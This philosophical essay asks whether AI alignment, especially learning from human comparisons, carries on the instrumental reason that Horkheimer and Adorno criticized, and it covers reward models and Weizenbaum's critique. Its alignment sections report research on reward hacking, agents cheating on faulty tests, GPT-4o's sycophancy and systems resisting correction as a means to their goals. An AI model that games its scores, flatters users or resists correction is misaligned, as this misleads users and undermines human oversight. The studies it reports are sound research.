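# Does AI alignment extend the instrumental reason that Horkheimer and Adorno criticized?

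## What Horkheimer and Adorno meant by instrumental reason

AI alignment is research on making artificial intelligence systems act in line with what people intend or value. One objection to it draws on Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, two German philosophers who argued in the 1940s that modern reason had been reduced to finding means to given ends and could no longer judge the ends themselves. On this view, alignment extends the same kind of reason to machines because it treats human values as objectives to optimize. Several authors make parts of this objection, but none states all of it, so the complete version is a reconstruction. Testing it therefore has to start with what Horkheimer and Adorno themselves claimed.

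Horkheimer (1895–1973) became director of the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt in 1930. The group around it, later called the Frankfurt School, had started from Marx. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodor Adorno (1903—1969)*, its members came to think that culture, mass entertainment and the family sustained oppression alongside economics. The Gestapo seized the Institute's building in 1933. Horkheimer went to Geneva, then New York, and in 1941 to the Los Angeles area, where he worked with the philosopher Adorno (1903–1969).

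Two books from this exile appeared in 1947, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* discusses them together. Horkheimer and Adorno wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* jointly and had circulated a typescript in 1944. Horkheimer wrote *Eclipse of Reason* alone, in English, from lectures he gave at Columbia University. Its German title translates as "On the Critique of Instrumental Reason", a phrase that fits the theme of both books.

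Horkheimer and Adorno (1947) wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment* to explain why humanity was sinking into barbarism when it had the means for something much better. They traced this more to enlightened thought itself, which fear of the truth had made rigid, than to the myths that fascists had concocted. But they write in the preface that they have no doubt that freedom in society depends on enlightenment thinking, and that they want to prepare a better concept of enlightenment. They use "enlightenment" to mean the advance of thought in general, which they trace back to Homer, and not only the eighteenth-century movement.

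### Subjective and objective reason

Instrumental reason is the use of reason only to find effective means to an end, without assessing the end itself. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer (1947) calls it subjective reason. He describes it as the power to classify, infer and deduce, whatever the subject matter, and says it ultimately amounts to the ability "to calculate probabilities" and so to fit the right means to a given end. He begins the book with an ordinary man who is asked to explain reason. The man answers that reasonable things are useful and that a reasonable person can work out what is useful. Horkheimer sees subjective reason behind this answer, which he takes as a symptom of a long change in Western thought.

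Someone deciding how to travel from Frankfurt to Geneva can compare fares and times and conclude that the train is better. But using subjective reason, she can judge whether the journey is worth making only by treating it as a means to something else, such as a job, and she can judge the job only in the same way. She never reaches a goal that is reasonable in itself, because "reasonable" here always means good for something else. For the same reason, she can rank two goals only if both serve a third. In practice, the series stops at an end that people take for granted, which Horkheimer thinks is self-preservation, either of the individual or of the community the individual depends on.

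Plato, Aristotle, the medieval scholastics and the German idealists believed the opposite, that reason exists in institutions, relations between classes and nature as well as in people's minds. Horkheimer calls this objective reason. On this view, reason can discover which ends are worth having, and a person's life is reasonable to the degree that it fits the order of the whole.

Objective reason included calculation, but only as a limited part of a larger rationality that supplied the standards. The old philosophers tried to reconcile the two. Plato, for example, argues in the *Republic* that someone who lives by objective reason will also live happily. Horkheimer grants that concepts such as the greatest good may sound mythological to modern readers, but he argues that people could once ask rationally about ends, and that the modern idea of reason leaves no place for that question.

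### How reason became formalized

Horkheimer argues that the faculty of thinking, by its own method, undid objective reason. People first used this faculty to criticize myth, exposing gods and spirits as creations of the human mind. Their criticism required concepts they regarded as adequate, so in demolishing one supposed order of things they built another. His example is Platonism, which transformed the Pythagorean theory of numbers, itself derived from mythology about the stars, into the theory of ideas, which posits a realm of objects beyond the thinking mind.

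The criticism then extended to these constructions as well, since if Zeus was a projection, the idea of the Good might be one too. Horkheimer writes that at some point thinking either became unable to conceive of such an objective order or began to dismiss it as a delusion, and that this dismissal gradually spread to the content of every rational concept. He calls the result formalized reason. It has lost its content, so no aim can be called reasonable in itself. He uses "subjectivized" and "formalized" almost interchangeably, though he admits that they differ in meaning.

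Horkheimer argues that justice, equality, happiness and tolerance are still aims. They keep some prestige from venerable documents, and some of them are in the constitutions of great countries. But no "rational agency" any longer has the authority to appraise them and connect them to an objective reality. By the standards of science, saying that justice is better in itself than injustice is as pointless as saying that red is more beautiful than blue. Horkheimer concludes that if powerful groups find a dictatorship useful and have a real chance of setting one up, nobody can raise an objection founded on reason. Only a danger to their own interests could rationally hold them back.

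Horkheimer's test case is Bertrand Russell, who held that judgments of fact can be true and that ethical judgments have no comparable property. Russell still called horrible things horrible. Horkheimer admires this inconsistency and argues that a consistent Russell would have to regard the evil he saw as an illusion. This inference is hasty, because a person can deny that "cruelty is wrong" states a fact and still oppose cruelty as a commitment, knowing that it is one. But such a person cannot tell a dictator that he has made a mistake in reasoning, and this is the loss that matters for Horkheimer's argument.

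Horkheimer distinguishes two ways in which subjective reason has gone wrong by this stage. Its formal aspect is its lack of relation to any objective content, which he associates with positivism, the doctrine that only observation and logic yield knowledge. Its instrumental aspect is its surrender to "heteronomous" contents, meaning ends that come from outside and not from one's own reasoning. He finds this above all in pragmatism, the school that judges ideas by their practical effects.

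Horkheimer and Adorno describe reason as both formal and instrumental, and a pocket calculator illustrates the difference. Its arithmetic is formal because it holds equally for a famine relief budget and a schedule of bribes. It is instrumental because the firm that bought the calculator uses it to do the sums the firm needs. It isn't obvious that formal reason must also be instrumental. A mathematician who loves theorems for their own sake, for example, seems to deal in pure form and serve nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this doubt and explains how Horkheimer and Adorno link the two. They equate formalism with the drive to make nature calculable, and they assimilate what is calculable to what is useful. A reader who rejects this link can accept one part of their diagnosis without the other.

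### Weber's two kinds of rational action

An earlier version of the distinction between means and ends appears in the German sociologist Max Weber's *Economy and Society*, which describes two kinds of rational action. An action is instrumentally rational (*zweckrational*) when the actor uses expectations about how things and other people will behave to pursue ends he has calculated. It is value-rational (*wertrational*) when the actor consciously believes in the value of the act for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success. A witness who tells the truth in court, knowing it will ruin her, acts value-rationally. Weber added that the more absolute the value, the more irrational the action looks from an instrumental point of view.

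In a footnote to *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer compares his own distinction to a related one in Weber's school, between functional and substantial rationality. He objects that Weber left no real room for reasoning about ends. If people's ultimate decisions are irrational from the outset, even "substantial" reason can only sort and correlate what they have already decided, which makes it functional too.

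Horkheimer's complaint also applies to value-rational action. The witness who acts consistently on her belief in truthfulness is value-rational, but so is a fanatic who acts just as consistently on a repellent belief, and Weber's category gives no way to distinguish between them. Horkheimer has found a real gap, but he does not show in the footnote that reason can fill it. He treats Weber's pessimism as a stage in reason's decline, which assumes that reason once had the power to judge ends.

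### Calculation, domination and neutral reason

*Dialectic of Enlightenment* adds a theory of how this kind of reason spread and the damage it does. Its first chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, takes Francis Bacon as the spokesman of the new science because he wanted knowledge for effective procedure and cared little for the satisfaction that people call truth. Under enlightenment, whatever fails "the standard of calculability and utility" becomes suspect. The mechanism is equivalence, in which market society makes unlike things comparable by reducing them to abstract quantities. Anything that resists conversion into numbers counts as illusion.

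Horkheimer and Adorno's sharpest example, from a later chapter, is insurance. They write that an insurance company is concerned with the ratio of deaths to liabilities, regardless of who dies. In their view, thought similarly becomes an automatic process, imitating the machine it has produced so that the machine can finally replace it.

Horkheimer and Adorno criticize enlightenment thought for assuming in advance that everything in the world can be treated like an unknown in an equation, which becomes something familiar before anyone has found its value. They do not object to analysis or mathematics as such.

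*Dialectic of Enlightenment* argues that dominating nature leads to dominating people. The argument is partly sociological. A more productive technical apparatus gives the groups that control it an advantage over everyone else, and people come to be treated like things, as when a dictator knows them only so far as he can manipulate them. The argument is also psychological, and Horkheimer and Adorno illustrate this part with the *Odyssey*. Odysseus has to sail past the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and orders them to row, and he has himself tied to the mast, where he can hear the song but can't act on it. The crew never learn what they are missing, and Odysseus is as constrained as they are. Horkheimer and Adorno take this to show that people must suppress their own impulses to master the outer world. In "The Revolt of Nature", a chapter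 of *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer concludes that the history of human efforts to subdue nature is also a history of people subduing one another.

*Domination by nature* (2025), an article in the journal *Thesis Eleven*, says the book's central claim is that active domination over nature ends in passive domination by it. The essay *Adorno and logic* explains that the urge to control nature is itself a natural impulse toward self-preservation, so people who believe they have risen above nature are obeying it. Recognizing this could weaken nature's control over them and let them ask whether it is right to follow the impulse or whether other goals are more desirable. They would then be reasoning about ends without having to rely on Plato's view of the cosmos.

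Horkheimer and Adorno support their argument with readings of Homer, Bacon and Sade and observations of America in the 1930s and 1940s. This evidence can reveal a pattern, but it cannot establish that power over nature always produces power over people. Horkheimer and Adorno do not call the process inescapable. They argue that language, weapons and machines must be available to everyone to work as instruments of power, so no ruler can fully control them. Jürgen Habermas and other critics later questioned much more forcefully whether the theory leaves Horkheimer and Adorno any form of reason with which to defend it.

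The excursus on *Juliette*, a novel by the Marquis de Sade, turns to morality. Kant defined enlightenment as people's emergence from self-imposed immaturity, meaning the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from another. Horkheimer and Adorno ask what reason then contributes of its own. On their reading of Kant's theory of knowledge, it contributes systematic unity by ordering concepts and deriving the particular from the general. By strict enlightenment standards, any substantial goal presented as a rational insight is a delusion, so reason is "neutral with regard to ends". Kant tried to derive a duty of mutual respect from a law of reason, but Horkheimer and Adorno find no support for it in his own *Critique of Pure Reason*. By that book's standard, they argue, a merchant who gave up a profit out of respect for the moral law would be a superstitious fool.

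Sade's libertines accept no guidance either. They plan their orgies with the coordination of a modern sports team, in which every member has a function and no moment is wasted, and formal reason gives no grounds for objecting. This neutrality is dangerous because reason with no purpose of its own "could be harnessed to any end". The formal emptiness that Horkheimer describes in *Eclipse of Reason* thus allows reason to be used as an instrument.

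The two books can seem to contradict themselves, since they describe reason as neutral about ends but also as always serving self-preservation. The excursus contains an answer. If all feelings and impulses are equally remote from reason, none has a better claim than another, and self-preservation becomes the most plausible guide by default. Horkheimer and Adorno also find a different promise in Kant, the idea of a free life together in which people resolve their conflicts in conscious solidarity. They think industrial society left this promise unfulfilled.

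### Identity thinking

In *Negative Dialectics* (1966), Adorno extended the criticism from the goals people pursue to how they describe things. "To think is to identify", he writes (collected in Alexopoulos 2026, *A Reader on Adorno for Hegel 13/13*). Every concept groups many things together and leaves out something about each one. Identity thinking is the habit of treating a thing as if its concept described it completely.

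*Adorno and logic* uses the example of a dog. Calling an animal a dog groups it with all other dogs without conveying what sets it apart. That is enough for a licensing office, but it doesn't help a child whose dog has died and whose parents offer another of the same breed.

Adorno agrees with Hegel that nobody can know anything without concepts, so he does not advise anyone to stop using them. Alexopoulos places him between Kant, who held that things in themselves cannot be known, and Hegel, who believed that reason could eventually grasp the whole. Adorno thinks people can glimpse a thing but never know all of it, and what they leave out shows up as contradiction in their theories. The most they can do is set several concepts around an object, each capturing part of the history that shaped it. He calls such a group a constellation and compares it to the combination of numbers that opens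 a lock. Even a good constellation remains incomplete, because the object's history continues and later events reveal aspects of its past that nobody could have seen before.

He also connects identity thinking to domination. When a thing seems to be nothing more than an instance of its kind, the mind seems able to grasp it completely. And he holds that people classify things in order to intervene in them. This second claim is harder to accept than the first, because it would make even astrophysics part of a project of control.

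Instrumental reason and identity thinking often appear together, but they are separate faults. A committee that argues for weeks about whether its goals are good avoids the first, but it falls into the second if it knows the people it serves only by the boxes ticked on a form. A doctor can reason instrumentally, taking the goal of health for granted, and still attend closely to each patient.

### What AI alignment is

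Engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour rule by rule. The system produces an output, some procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers so that outputs with higher scores become more likely. The system's objective is the quantity that training or design leads it to increase, which researchers also call a reward function or a utility function. In a video game, the objective may be the points. For a chatbot, the score often comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned from human comparisons to rate answers.

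Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling system to shorten the average wait for treatment. The system may find a better timetable, but it may also fill the day with quick cases while patients with complicated illnesses wait, or remove people from the list before their wait counts toward the average. The software would be working correctly in all these cases. The hospital also cared about things it left out of the objective, and a system that searches hard for a better score will sacrifice them. A more capable system makes this worse because it finds more ways to improve the score, including ways nobody at the hospital thought to forbid.

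Training can also go wrong when the objective is right. The system may learn to pursue something that only correlated with high scores during training and that stops serving the objective once conditions change.

Researchers especially fear capable systems because some steps are useful for almost any objective. Acquiring money, computing power and access to other machines helps, and so does staying switched on, because a system that is turned off cannot pursue its objective. A system that plans well but has the wrong objective would therefore have a reason to resist correction when people most need to correct it, even without malice or fear of death. Self-preservation would be a means to nearly every end for such a machine, whereas Horkheimer describes it as the end left over when reason can no longer rank ends.

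The machine in this scenario comes close to Horkheimer's definition of subjective reason: it calculates probabilities and fits means to a given end without evaluating whether the end is worth what must be sacrificed for it. Alignment researchers worry about that prospect as much as critical theorists do. In much of their work, they try to give the machine a better end, and the dispute is over whether this changes the kind of reason the machine uses or only the end it serves.

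## How alignment research turns values into objectives

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so researchers training chatbots asked people to compare answers and had an algorithm infer a score from their choices. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the clearest case of what the objection describes, because it turns something people care about into a number for a machine to increase.

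*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They collect human comparisons of answers and train a reward model on them. Then they adjust the language model over many rounds so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

### From a choice to a score

The rater only reads a prompt and two answers and marks the answer she prefers. Because she is comparing them, she may be choosing the less bad of two wrong answers. Companies buy these choices from data vendors in weekly batches, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as one of the smaller ones.

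The reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number for each prompt and answer. Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from the 1950s. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

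The right-hand side is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives A about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula.

Suppose a café owner asks a chatbot for a customer review to put on her website. Answer A is a lively review by an invented customer. Answer B is a short template that she can send to real customers. Out of 100 raters, 75 choose A because it reads well, and 25 choose B because they think a fake review is a lie. The formula fits these choices best when it gives A a probability of 0.75, which means

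r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.1

Now suppose she asks for a birthday greeting. Every rater finds answer A warmer, but so slightly that each picks it only about three times in four. The score gap is again 1.1, even though a quarter of the raters reject the fake review on principle and nobody would mind receiving either greeting.

The comparisons determine only the difference between two answers' scores, since adding 10 to both changes no prediction. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, their choices also don't establish whether a good joke is worth more than good medical advice. The market equivalence that Horkheimer and Adorno criticized goes further, since prices put everything for sale on one scale.

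### What the score leaves out

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) proved in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that more data of the same kind would not help. Three different populations could produce the 75% figure, and their anonymous data would be identical. In the first, every rater wavers and picks A three times in four. In the second, three quarters of raters always pick A and the rest never do. In the third, half prefer A and the other half can't compare the two answers but have to choose, so they toss a coin. A developer who knew which population she had might average out the wavering, give the two committed camps different answers, or ask the undecided raters a further question, but she can't tell from the data which to do.

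The developer can find out by asking differently. If she asks each rater the same question twice, the waverers contradict themselves 37.5% of the time and the committed raters never do. In the third population the figure is 25%. An "I can't say" button would reveal the undecided half directly. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on simulated raters, and they assume that undecided people choose as if flipping a fair coin. That assumption favours the developer, since undecided people who lean one way would make the data even harder to interpret. A year earlier, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proved a related result, that a broad class of statistical estimators cannot recover how widely preferences vary between people unless the data include information about the raters.

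Some preferences do not fit the formula. A person may prefer A to B for its honesty, B to C for its warmth, and C to A for its brevity. No three numbers can represent this cycle, because if r(A) is above r(B) and r(B) is above r(C), then r(C) cannot be above r(A). *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the known violations of the Bradley-Terry assumption.

Raters often mark how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers commonly discard this and keep only which answer was preferred. Meta kept it for its Llama 2 model, training for a wider gap between the two answers' scores when the preference was stronger. There is evidence that these strength ratings are informative. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) examined cases in a public dataset called HelpSteer3 where all but one of the raters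 agreed on which answer was better. The stronger their preference, the more likely the remaining rater was to share it. But the strength of a preference doesn't show the reason for it, since someone who finds answer A hilarious and someone who finds it dishonest can both go to the end of the scale.

The last step of the method can almost erase the minority's view. Developers subtract a penalty from the score when the system departs from the model it started as, and the smaller the penalty's weight, λ, the more the score counts. If training found the best possible trade-off, it would multiply the odds of A against B by exp(gap/λ). With λ at 1, the odds of the fake review triple. With λ at 0.1, they rise by a factor of 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000, and the café owner practically always gets the fake review. Real training falls short of this optimum but shifts the odds in the same direction,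 so a 75% majority among raters can become near unanimity in the system's behaviour, even though 25 people called the review a lie. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative that skips the separate reward model, relies on the same formula and has the same problem.

### The preferentist assumptions

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that methods like this one rest on a "preferentist" view, a term they borrow from the philosophy of welfare. They break it into four theses:

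- People behave roughly as if they were maximizing the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility function can represent.
- Being rational means maximizing expected utility, that is, choosing the act whose probability-weighted value is highest, and designers should hold AI systems to this standard.
- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
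- An AI system that serves many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a cluster of four views rather than a theory that anyone holds in full, but they think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them.

Learning from comparisons relies on the first thesis when it infers scores from choices. The Bradley-Terry formula is a special case of a more general model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). The number β measures how reliably people pick the option they value more. When β is zero they choose at random, and as it grows they approach perfect choice. The café data show only that β times the difference in utility is 1.1. Careless raters with a strong preference for A could produce the same figure as careful raters with a weak one. So even someone who accepts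 the first thesis cannot take the score as a measure of how much people want A.

Pooling 100 raters into one score relies on the fourth thesis, and it can hide a lot of disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared how crowdworkers and screened experts judged the same pairs of answers from six models. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs but ranked the models in the same order. The matching rankings were partly luck, since the same amount of disagreement would have an 86% chance of reordering a list of ten models.

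*Beyond Preferences* makes a deeper criticism of the concept of preference itself. To say that someone prefers A to B can mean that she tends to choose it, that she likes it more, or that she judges it better all things considered. None of these meanings includes her reason. Philosophers call such concepts thin, and contrast them with thick ones such as cruelty or honesty, which both describe an act and evaluate it. The raters who chose the template had a thick reason, that a fake review is a lie, but the data record only that they ranked the template higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this matters for new cases, because people's preferences follow from their reasons. A system that knew the reason could infer that these raters would also object to an invented patient in a charity appeal, which it could not infer just from learning that they like templates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues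 add that using a single scale means assuming people can always trade one value off against another.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds an older finding from psychology that people often say they want one thing but do another, because their circumstances constrain them or they are giving up one value for another. A choice can therefore misrepresent a person's values even before anyone turns it into a number.

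Defenders of the method can reasonably reply that the reward model is a large neural network that reads the whole answer, and that it may learn to spot deception if this helps it predict what raters choose. The score can then be thin while the process that produces it draws on thick concepts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this reply, since they think language models may approximate the meaning of many such concepts. But the reward model gives the system being trained only the score. A system that avoids fake reviews because they deceive people therefore gets the same reward as one that avoids them because templates score well, so training cannot directly favour the first.

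### How common these assumptions are

*Beyond Preferences* calls preferentism dominant but doesn't count papers to show it. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) counted how alignment papers treat values. They started with four influential papers on training with human feedback, each cited more than 1,000 times, and gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them and mention value alignment. They sorted these by citations and dropped the ones that used the phrase only in passing, which left 94. Five co-authors annotated the papers, with two reading each one and answering 13 questions about it, such as whether it defines values and whether it treats them as measurable.

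The table gives their main results, how often the readers agreed, and kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Finding | Share of papers | Readers' agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
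| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.47 |
| Uses utility maximization | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
| Describes values thinly | 66% | 53% | 0.24 |

They also found that 91% of the papers do not specify which group of people the system should follow, and that only 29 of the 94 report how many raters took part.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, but agreement averages about 70% across the fifteen items for which they report it. Kappa can understate agreement when nearly all the answers are the same, which helps explain the modest values for measurability and utility maximization. It doesn't explain the result on thin descriptions, where two readers gave the same answer barely more than half the time, so the 66% figure is weak evidence.

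The choice of starting papers matters more. A paper that builds on these four will probably train a system on comparisons, which maximizes a score by construction. Smart and colleagues say the 87% is unsurprising. The 79% is more informative, because the method doesn't force researchers to leave values undefined. However, the kappa of 0.22 suggests that the readers did not fully agree on what counts as a definition.

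*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) gives some support from a differently drawn sample of 172 papers published up to November 2023. The search extended to virtue ethics, the social contract and multi-agent systems. McKinlay and colleagues also complain that definitions are often shallow or missing, although they mean definitions of "value alignment", not of "values". Their sample contains work on norms and ethical theories that has little to do with fitting scores to choices, and they define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. So preferentism does not describe all alignment research, but it does describe the tradition behind commercial chatbots, which the objection is mostly about.

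### When the score displaces the value

The hospital's scheduling system could fail because its objective left things out. A learned score can also fail because it is less reliable on answers unlike the ones raters compared. Among ordinary answers, the friendly ones may also tend to be helpful, so a score that partly tracks friendliness works well enough. But a hard search for high-scoring answers also turns up some that score well only because the reward model overrates them. Exploiting flaws in the grading to earn a high score is called reward hacking.

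Lambert describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment that shows when this starts. The researchers split their human comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. Then they trained a chatbot to score highly on the first model. Its scores on both models rose until about 150,000 training samples, after which further gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. Since both halves came from the same dataset, the chatbot was by then mostly learning the quirks of one reward model. Lambert thinks developers can limit this but never fully prevent it, because the reward is itself a learned estimate.

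Sometimes a reward model predicts people's preferences accurately and the result is still bad. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it extremely flattering to users. When one user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the chatbot called this incredibly powerful. Lambert notes that comparisons can reinforce such behaviour if raters weigh support too heavily and accuracy too lightly. People like agreement, so even a perfect model of their choices would reward it. This failure is better evidence for the preferentist diagnosis than a faulty reward model would be, because the preferences themselves are a poor guide to what people value.

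An AI agent can pursue a measure over a value even when its instructions state the value plainly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. The agents cheated in 4 of 68 cases when they had no information about how the system accepted work, and in 30 of 68 when Vaid told them, in one added sentence, that it accepts code that passes the visible tests. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

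The tests were meant to check whether the code worked, but for many agents passing them became the aim. Learning to cheat from the shared record can't explain the effect of the single sentence, because the agents in that case had no cheat to copy. This simpler explanation may still explain some of the cheating, since many agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected.

The experiment gives the objection only limited support. Vaid used finished models and did not train them further, so the results show how agents respond to a measure, not how training on a measure shapes them. Also, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. If so, training can also produce systems that follow a stated rule when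 a measure favors breaking it.

### From comparisons to written principles

Leading laboratories no longer rely on comparisons alone. For mathematics and programming, they often reward answers that a program can check, without using preferences. For conduct, they have begun to write down what they want. Anthropic introduced the first large-scale version of this approach, Constitutional AI, in 2022. In the first stage, a language model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers train it on the revisions. In the second, a model picks the better of two answers according to a principle, and these picks replace human comparisons. The procedure described above then turns these preferences into a score.

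Later documents are more detailed. In 2024, OpenAI published its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It also trained reasoning models such as o1 to refer to written policies. Anthropic's current constitution for Claude explains the reasons for its guidance. Lambert reports that a lead researcher on Claude's character has said Anthropic uses the document in supervised learning, where a model learns to reproduce example texts. Lambert thinks it is probably used in other stages of training too.

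Rubrics set written standards for individual prompts. One language model writes a checklist for a request, another grades each answer against it, and the weighted result becomes the reward. One of Lambert's examples is a request for five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its rubric has ten items, including naming exactly five objects and conveying "a sense of intrigue and mystery". In a template for science questions, meeting an essential criterion can earn up to five points, and a common mistake loses one or two. Rubrics include the reasons that a bare comparison leaves out, but they give each reason a weight and add the weights up to a number.

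Whether the objection applies to written principles depends on how developers use them. Supervised learning also minimizes a number, but that number measures how badly the model predicts a text, not the worth of an answer, so a model could in principle learn the reasons in a document without anyone scoring them. When a grader uses the same document to mark answers, training again optimizes a score, and the system can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes just as it exploited the reward model's.

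Even then, a written rule against deceiving customers improves on the café example, where 25 raters objected to the fake review without recording why. The rule includes the reason, and people outside the company can read it, dispute it and ask for a change. But they can't see how much the rule counts, because laboratories do not publish how they balance human comparisons, AI feedback and written documents. Lambert says it is a major unknown how much effort laboratories put into making models follow their specifications.

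## The objection, premise by premise

As a numbered argument, the objection has four premises:

1. Alignment represents what people value as objectives for a machine to increase.
2. To represent an end in this way is to treat it as given and beyond rational assessment.
3. Reason that treats ends in this way is the formalized reason that Horkheimer and Adorno criticized.
4. Formalized reason is defective and tends toward domination.

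It concludes that alignment extends the defect to machines, even when alignment succeeds.

The objection differs from the usual worries about AI because it applies "even when alignment succeeds." A hospital scheduling system that drops complicated patients to shorten the average wait has failed by anyone's standard, and alignment researchers would try to fix it. The objection also applies to a system that does exactly what the hospital meant, because that system would still calculate how to achieve aims it never examines.

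The first premise fits chatbots trained on human comparisons, the tradition that Smart and colleagues audited, but it fits written principles less well. The second premise needs the closest look because it moves the argument from an engineering technique to an attitude toward ends. On the fourth premise, Horkheimer writes that subjective reason loses its power to discover new kinds of content, and he compares it to a razor blade sharpened too often. The Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) disputes the link to domination. It reads *Dialectic of Enlightenment* the other way round, with domination in society corrupting reason.

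### Who holds which part

This argument is a reconstruction from several writers, not all of whom would accept the whole. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, came closest to making all of it, decades before anyone trained a chatbot on human comparisons. In 1966 he released ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks into questions. He considered it a gimmick that gave an illusion of understanding, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone, and some of his colleagues predicted cheap automated therapy for everyone, as The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* recounts. He responded with *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in which he argued that the limits on using computers depend on what people ought to do, whatever computers become able to do. Since nobody knew how to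 make computers wise, he reasoned, people should not give them "tasks that demand wisdom".

Weizenbaum devoted a chapter to attacking what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason". A lecture from the University of St Andrews, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, retells his example. During the Vietnam War, a group of scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed the widespread use of landmines instead. They had started from a judgment about an end, but felt they could present it only as a better means.

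Weizenbaum had made a similar complaint four years earlier in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972). He wrote that people rightly see large data banks and computer networks as a threat but let technology determine which question they ask. A simple man might ask, "Do we need these things?" The technological question is what "electronic wizardry" will make them safe. Much of technical alignment addresses the second kind of question, since it assumes that someone will build capable systems and looks for ways to make them safe. Some alignment researchers also ask whether anyone should build such systems, but that question lies outside the technical work.

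Weizenbaum also comes close to the fourth premise. In a passage quoted in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*, he writes that science and technology are sustained by their translation into "power and control".

Weizenbaum's colleagues in AI disagreed about his book. Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, described it as being about the immorality of using computers for tasks that only humans should do. He wrote in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that even experts could use its challenge to sharpen their moral criteria. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", was hostile. In his review, *An Unreasonable Book* (1976), he warned that moralizing as vehement and vague as Weizenbaum's invites abuse by people in authority. He also thought using a program as a therapist would be moral if it cured people.

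In his remark about therapy, McCarthy takes the cure as the end and considers only whether the program achieves it, which can look like exactly what Weizenbaum was attacking. A defender of Weizenbaum could say that patients go to therapy partly to be understood by another person. But McCarthy's worry about vagueness is fair. If only some tasks demand wisdom, somebody has to decide which ones, and a critic who gives no criterion leaves that decision to whoever has power.

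The philosopher Ian Angus (1979), in *Wisdom and Machines*, found a related gap from the opposite political direction. He praised Weizenbaum for showing that the computer physically embodies instrumental reason, but thought Weizenbaum described the effects of this kind of reason without explaining why societies choose it. Angus knew of only one hypothesis, the Frankfurt School's, which traces it to the dominance of market exchange. He also wondered what concept of judgment could overcome instrumental reason. Weizenbaum wanted people to respect the context in which words and actions have meaning, but thinking that never leaves its context cannot criticize tradition.

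The writer Evgeny Morozov applies the complaint to present-day AI in *The AI We Deserve* (Boston Review, 2024). He argues that since the 1950s AI researchers have defined intelligence as the pursuit of goals. His early example is the General Problem Solver, a 1957 program that used "means-ends analysis" and worked best with a clearly defined goal and fixed rules. Morozov thinks such programs copied the instrumental reason of clerks and administrators because governments, companies and armies paid for the research.

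Morozov contrasts this with "ecological reason", in which people find their ends as they go along. He takes the idea from Hans Otto Storm, an engineer and novelist who imagined a Stone Age man strolling through a field of stones, well fed and thinking about nothing much. The man notices a stone that would almost do as a spearhead, and only then decides to make a spear. If the spearhead goes wrong, he can find another use for the stone. Morozov says he built a language-learning app in a similar way. While using one AI service, he noticed a feature that made him wonder whether he could connect the service to two others.

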